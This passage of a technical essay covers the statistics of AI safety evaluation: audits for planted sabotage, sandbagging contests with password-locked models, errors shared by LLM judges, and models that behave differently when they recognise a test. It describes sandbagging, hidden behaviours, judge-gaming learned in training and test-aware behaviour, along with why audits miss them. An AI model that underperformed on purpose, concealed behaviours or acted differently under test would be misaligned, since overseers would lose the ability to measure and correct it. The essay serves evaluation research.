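The choice of control made a large difference. Both harmless controls misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the averages of two of the three saboteurs didn't stand out against them. Compared with the released model, all three saboteurs would have looked bad, but so would both controls.

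Five models, three saboteurs and two harmless controls, are too few to estimate a detection rate. An audit that finds only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would clear both controls a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to conceal their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit would catch a model that sabotages openly.

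### Why ten clean audits are weaker than they look

If one audit finds 35.5% of hidden behaviours, it is tempting to multiply. Ten independent audits would all miss a behaviour with probability 0.645¹⁰, or about 1%. This is correct only if every behaviour is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that an audit finds half of behaviours 70% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The average is still 35.5%, but the chance of missing a behaviour every time is now

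0.5 × 0.30¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

| Clean audits | Behaviours missed if all are equally hard | Behaviours missed if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 41.6% | 53.5% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 45.2% |

The first few audits find nearly all the behaviours that are easy to find. Any behaviour that remains is almost certainly hard to find, and each further audit has a 1% chance of finding it. If the prior probability that the model has such a behaviour is 10%, the probability after ten clean audits is still 4.8%, whereas simple multiplication would give 0.14%.

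Real detection rates vary a lot too. The default agent in AuditBench found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. On one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, an audit of ten runs would miss the scepticism about half the time.

Adding a different method can help more than repeating the same one. With the summaries from Petri, the agent found the excessive agreement in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. If the four models with each behaviour are equally hard to audit, two runs with chat alone would miss the excessive agreement 54% of the time, while one run with chat alone and one with Petri's summaries would miss it 26% of the time. The mixed pair would miss the concern for animal welfare only slightly more often, 2.6% of the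 time instead of 0.4%. Petri is therefore worth adding here, even though its overall success rate is lower than that of chat alone.

Different methods can share blind spots. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, it had the same problems as another of the company's agents, which struggled with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion. Evaluators should therefore run both methods on the same planted models and count how often both miss the planted behaviour, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

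Repeated runs on the same behaviours also add little to what evaluators know about the average detection rate. AuditBench's 896 runs per set of tools cover only 14 behaviours. If detection rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 30/√14 = 8 points as an estimate for other behaviours of the same kind, however many runs there are. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of such behaviours, evaluators would have to plant 29 different ones and the audit would have to find all 29.

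An audit that finds no sabotage can set a much lower upper limit on the overall rate than on the rate for a particular kind of task. If 2,000 independent conversations contain no sabotage, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate across such conversations is below 0.15%. But if the model would sabotage only a certain kind of coding task, and only 50 of the conversations involve one, the 95% upper limit for those tasks is about 6%.

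### Capability tests with known hidden ability

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities also counts as finding nothing. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out, perhaps because the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). To measure how much a test misses, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built some of the first password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could therefore compare a model's scores with and without the password, then test how much of the gap further training would close without it.

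A few good demonstrations usually closed most of the gap between the models' performance with and without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poorer demonstrations left a gap. Models shown demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password. Rewarding correct answers instead of showing demonstrations also worked in many cases, but it could fail when the model rarely produced a correct answer.

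Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used password-locked models in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, of which two, called Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. These are the scores with and without the password, along with those of Llama 3.3 70B, from which both models came:

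| Model and test | Measured score | Score with password | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Cedar, hacking (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 58% | 56% |
| Cedar, science (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 41% | 56% |

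On the hacking test, Cedar scored barely half of what it could have. The gap between its measured score and what it could do ranged from 4 to 37 points across the five tests, so an evaluator who learned the gap on one test couldn't use it to correct the score on another.

The score with the password may also be too low. Oak reached only 41% on the hacking test with its password, 15 points below the original Llama. In a later experiment, training on a single correct example raised its score by about 35 points, to well above its score with the password. Evaluators should therefore treat the password score as a minimum for the model's true ability.

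In the first phase of the contest, the investigators could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but wrongly flagged all three harmless models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. Their sensitivity was 0.5 and their specificity was 0, which gives a Youden's J of −0.5.

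In the second phase, the team could also train the models. They now caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but they withdrew their correct verdict on Oak because they had no time to train it on the hacking test. That left them with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

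The practice round shows that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless models are tested. All three harmless models in that round were unmodified, and the investigators flagged none of them. In the main contest, two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model that appeared larger than it was. The investigators flagged all three in the first phase. The sandbagging models were also harder to detect in the main contest, which may have made the investigators more suspicious overall. Still, testing only unmodified models could make an audit seem far less prone to false alarms than it will be on a model with unusual but harmless training.

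### Recovering ability without proving intent

Training on one correct example of a test question was the most effective method in the contest, and raised Cedar above its password score on every test. But it also raised one harmless model's science score by ten points, because ordinary models don't always show their full ability either. An increase after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging.

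If the goal is to estimate what the model can do, the reason for the low score doesn't matter, and the higher score is usually the better estimate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the relevant task to bring out hidden ability, even when they can't tell whether a model was sandbagging.

Such training can raise a model's score above its true ability if the example gives away the answer. The opponent in the tic-tac-toe test always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, including those of harmless models. Evaluators should check that the training example doesn't contain a solution that works for the whole test.

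The training also has to cover the ability in question. A science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on many tasks. But Oak underperformed only on hacking, and examples from other tests hardly changed its hacking score. An evaluator who trained Oak only on those examples might have concluded that it had no hidden ability.

Both groups warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found some support for this in a toy task, where small models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards. A score that stays low after training is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the success with Cedar and Oak might suggest.

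## When the correction cannot be trusted

Correcting a score takes knowledge from outside the test, such as trusted labels, a planted behaviour or a password that unlocks a hidden ability. With trusted labels, an evaluator can at least find out whether a judge is weak or makes more errors on one model than on another. This outside knowledge may be missing because people disagree about the right label or nobody has trusted labels. It may also no longer apply because someone used the score to choose or train the model, or because the model behaves differently under test. The correction formulas still return a number in these cases, but it can be further from the truth than the raw score.

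### When more than one label is reasonable

Suppose people mark 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Thirty are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless, and a careful reader would accept either label for the other 30. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A form that allows only one answer per comment hides it. If most people choose "not toxic" for the ambiguous comments, the majority labels will show 30 toxic comments and 70 harmless ones.

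Two judges then grade the same comments:

| | Mistakes on the 70 clear comments | Label for the 30 ambiguous comments | Agreement with the majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 | Not toxic | 90% |
| Judge B | 0 | Toxic | 70% |

An evaluator who goes by agreement will choose judge A, although judge B never gave a label that a careful reader would reject.

The correction can also fail when the share of ambiguous comments changes. Against the majority labels, judge B has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 40/70, or 0.57. In a new batch, 30 comments are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 10 are ambiguous. Judge B marks 40% of them toxic, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of (0.40 + 0.57 − 1) / 0.57, or about −5%. The majority labels would give 30%. The judge didn't change, but its specificity rose to 0.86 because the new batch has fewer ambiguous comments.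 A negative rate is obviously wrong, but many bad corrections fall between 0 and 1 and look plausible.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected through validation with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected with "response sets", in which raters mark every label they find reasonable.

Collecting more forced choices doesn't solve the problem. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, that could mean 30% think only "toxic" is right, or that 60% would accept both labels and half of them picked "toxic". An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that even with error-free raters, forced choices reveal the response sets only if every possible response set has its own answer option. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit because it estimates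 how people would answer the form they were given.

Indeterminacy can be detected when several people label the same items and may give more than one label. The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "either label is reasonable". In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with this option selected judges as good as three forced-choice ratings did. Ordinary rater mistakes often mattered less for choosing between judges, because they affect every judge's measured accuracy in a similar way, but they could strongly bias an estimate of how common toxicity is.

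The evaluator can then report that 30% of the original comments are clearly toxic and 60% are toxic on at least one reasonable reading. If a written policy specifies which figure matters, that figure is the estimand. Otherwise, the report should include both.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests and no certain way to tell who is ill. They use latent-class models, which estimate both the true state and the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree. Evaluators can apply the same method to LLM judges.

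Estimating the true rate and the judges' error rates from verdicts alone requires at least as many independent numbers as unknowns. Two judges can produce four patterns of verdicts for an answer: both pass it, both fail it, only the first passes it, or only the second does. The shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns (the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity). A third judge raises the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

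| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one model | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two models | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one model | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one model | 15 | 9 |
| Three judges with any pattern of shared errors | 7 | 15 |

A typhoid study in Nairobi, *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, used three tests because it had only one population of patients. The design in the second row comes from Hui and Walter. *Bayesian evaluation of three serological tests for the diagnosis of bovine brucellosis* describes its conditions, which are that the two populations have different true rates and that each test has the same error rates in both. LLM judges often fail the second condition when the two populations are outputs from different models.

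The first four rows also assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, writes out the resulting equation for three positive results. For judges, the share of answers that all three pass is

θ × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *Se*₃ + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *Sp*₃)

Multiplying the error rates is correct only if one judge's mistake on an answer doesn't make another judge's mistake more likely. Without that assumption, the model needs a separate probability for each pattern, which gives the 15 unknowns in the last row.

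The equations also have a solution with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the judges pass correct answers more often than wrong ones, meaning that Youden's J is positive. Even a poor judge can meet this requirement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies a latent-class model to repeated verdicts from one LLM, reports on a small model that met it with a J of about 0.09 while accepting 78.6% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many independent verdicts from such a model would accept nearly every wrong answer.

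### How shared errors pass for accuracy

Suppose three judges grade 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct. Each judge passes 90% of the correct answers. Of the 400 wrong answers, 300 are plainly wrong, and each judge passes 10% of them. The other 100 are convincing, and each judge passes 90% of them. Each judge therefore has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and gives the model a score of 0.66.

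Nothing in the verdicts distinguishes a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. The latent-class model therefore puts all 700 of them in the same class:

| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The estimate is less accurate than the raw score, and the judges look better than they are. Adding ten more judges with the same weakness would make the estimate more precise without changing its value.

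*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that ignoring dependence between tests can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends checking whether judges' verdicts remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the true labels. This check needs at least four judges, because a model fitted to three has no degrees of freedom left for a test. It can reveal that two judges share a habit the others lack, but it would find nothing in the example above, because the model has already treated the errors common to all the judges as truth.

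### How often language models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. When one of the models served as the answer key, it usually overrated weaker models, because it marked their answers correct whenever they made the same mistake.

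Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one.

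Some of these apparent errors may be cases where the judges agreed on a defensible minority label, because Kohli deliberately took a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. But such ambiguity is unlikely to explain all of them, because even when all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. The panel was also worth only about two judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

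Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard weaker judges found each pair hardly changed the correlation among leading models.

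Treating every verdict as independent evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and had ten open-model judges compare each pair. On one category of questions, a test that counted all 1,000 votes separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. On maths questions, the two tests almost always agreed. The evaluator should therefore count each item once, however many judges grade it.

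### Finding contradictions without labels

An evaluator can prove that models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because both have accepted the false one.

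Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, the models agree on 4.2% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.0%.

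This explains why choosing models from different families helped so little in their experiments with 15 open models. With one kind of linear probe, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly. Probes had less false agreement than the models' written answers (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate, since their errors were no less correlated.

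For one pair of models, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. Counting contradictions gives only a minimum, because two models that accept a false claim and reject the true claim that conflicts with it don't contradict themselves. Models trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of this kind, so a lack of contradictions is poor evidence that they are right.

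### When someone has selected or trained on the score

A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the winner will usually report too high a score. Suppose all ten have a true accuracy of 80% and each is scored on 400 questions, which gives a standard error of two points. The best score stays below a given level only if all ten scores do. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one score is less than *z* standard errors above the truth, the chance for all ten is Φ(*z*)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) is 0.933, or *z* = 1.50. The median winning score is therefore 1.5 standard errors too high, and the average is 1.54.

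| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 86.5% |

These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent. If all versions answer the same questions, they share some of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the excess is half as large. Part of the winner's lead is also real if the versions really differ.

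*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) discusses the same problem when an evaluator searches for the most informative combination of judges' verdicts. It recommends measuring the winner on a separate sample or using confidence limits that hold for all candidates at once. The second option is simple for ten versions of a model. Each version gets a 99.5% interval, which extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction instead of 2.0, and the winner's interval remains valid.

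New questions remove the luck but not the judge's errors, which can also inflate the score when answers are selected. Suppose a developer generates answers to each question until the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 passes one, then reports the judge's score on the passed answers. That score is 100%, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects to (1.00 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 117%. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt, 82% of the selected answers are correct. The old error rates no longer apply because the judge passed every selected answer, right or wrong. On this set its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so J is zero and no correction is possible.

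Training can also make the correction wrong. In the earlier example, a quarter of the wrong answers were convincing, and the judge's specificity was 0.7. If training rewards answers that the judge passes, the model may learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose half of its wrong answers are now convincing, while the model is still right 60% of the time. The judge still passes 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of plain ones, so its specificity falls to 0.5. The model's score rises from 0.66 to 0.74, and correcting it with the old specificity gives 0.73. The evaluator would report a gain of 13 points even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

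A growing gap between the training judge's scores and fresh human labels is the clearest sign that the model has learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. The remedy is to estimate the final model's accuracy from human labels on a random sample of its outputs. A second LLM judge is a cheaper check, but it may well accept the same wrong answers.

### When the model behaves differently under test

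An instrument can measure a model's behaviour in a test perfectly and still give the wrong answer about its behaviour in use. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of test prompts as tests and never misbehaves on them. On the rest, it misbehaves as often as it would in deployment. The deployment rate is then the test rate divided by 1 − *q*. For a test rate of 2%, this gives:

| Share of test prompts recognised | Rate in deployment |
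|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 20% |

The formula depends on *q*, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. One option is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for such statements in responses from six open models, and it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this result doesn't show that *q* is low. Estimating *q* with a probe is no more reliable, because the probe may respond to the format of the prompt rather than to the model's awareness.

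Evaluators can vary how a prompt describes the situation and see whether behaviour changes. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, but it also fell, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that testing has little effect on compliance. A prompt that says the situation is real is also unusual, so the response to it may not match what the model does with ordinary users.

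The averages hide large differences between models. One framing lowered a model's compliance by 44 points, and describing the situation as hypothetical raised another's by 30. In a control with harmless requests, repeating identical prompts changed the results by less than one point. The effects were also hard to detect without a good judge. An LLM judge found 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and framing, but a keyword search found only one.

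### Steering as a correction

A more ambitious approach changes the model's activations during the test so that it behaves as it would in deployment. To check whether this works, researchers need a model whose deployment behaviour they already know.

In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it writes type hints during tests but not in deployment. (Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds.) They then trained it further to write type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering direction to its activations made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. The researchers had derived the direction from the original model, before any of this training, so the direction could not have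 depended on the planted behaviour.

This shows that steering can work as a correction in at least one case. The result is clear because type hints are harmless and easy to count. But a model that hides harmful behaviour for its own reasons may respond differently.

Heidari and colleagues derived their steering directions from the same 16 pairs of prompts as Hua, and steering with them made other open models mention being tested more often. Steering the opposite way, towards "deployment", did not consistently make the models mention it less, but they rarely mentioned it even without steering. The study also measured only what the models wrote about being tested, not whether they behaved as they would in deployment, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

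Strong steering damaged the models' output, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses. A safety test might count these as refusals, making the steered model look safer than it is. Steering could also make a model look less safe than it is. If it simply weakens the model's tendency to refuse, the extra harmful responses aren't evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

An evaluator who uses steering should therefore check that the steered model can still do ordinary tasks, in addition to making the usual comparison with random directions. The most direct remedy is to measure the model's behaviour in deployment. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample of cases where each has a known chance of selection. Auditing real use this way requires no assumption about whether the model recognises tests, but the evidence is available only after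 release, and finding rare behaviour takes a very large sample.

### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't establish exact error rates may still be able to find a range for the true rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that without some limit on the judges' errors, the true rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many judges there are, because their verdicts might be unrelated to the truth. Setting minimum values for the judges' sensitivity and specificity is enough to narrow the range.

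Suppose a judge marks a share *p* of responses positive, its sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity is at least *b*. It marks at least *a* × θ of all responses positive, so θ can't exceed *p*/*a*. It marks at least *b* × (1 − θ) negative, so 1 − θ can't exceed (1 − *p*)/*b*. Together,

1 − (1 − *p*)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *p*/*a*

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 marked 56.2% of 1,000 responses as toxic. The lower confidence limits for its sensitivity and specificity were 0.755 and 0.823, which puts the true rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. Experts had found 65.0%. (A full analysis would measure the error rates on separate responses and allow for sampling error in the 56.2%, which would widen the range.)

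The range is narrower if the evaluator also knows upper limits for the error rates. Suppose the judge in the running example gives the model a score of 0.66, and its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.60 and 0.80. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives its lowest result, 0.47, with the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity. The opposite combination gives the highest result, 0.71. If the model needs an accuracy of at least 40%, it passes whatever the exact error rates are within these limits. If it needs 60%, the evaluator has to collect more labels or report that the test is inconclusive.

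### Combining instruments with different errors

Combining instruments helps only if each adds information that the others lack. In the toxicity example, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts put the true rate between 35.1% and 78.5%, and Claude 2's put it between 10.5% and 90.6%. Both ranges contain GPT-4's range, so adding these two judges did not narrow it. Recording only how many judges voted positive on each response, and not which ones, widened the range to 30.8–78.8%. Evaluators should therefore store each judge's verdicts separately.

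A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. On a second set of sentence pairs, the majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2%. Methods that weight the judges by estimated accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. The errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But this independence is of little use if the added judges are often wrong. On the same data, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

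Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A more promising option is an instrument that works in a different way, such as running a program to see whether it works or asking an expert to check a claim against its source. Its errors still need measuring, but they are less likely to come from whatever makes an answer convincing to a language model.

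### Withholding the claim

Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful and no second instrument is available. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends correcting a score only if the calibration data cover the target and the judge is informative. Otherwise, the evaluator should report a set of possible values. The same applies to rankings, where the evidence might only support placing a model between second and fifth.

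Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable. An evaluator can still publish what the model did in such tests, including any harmful behaviour, and how often it mentioned being tested. Harmful behaviour in the tests is still evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.
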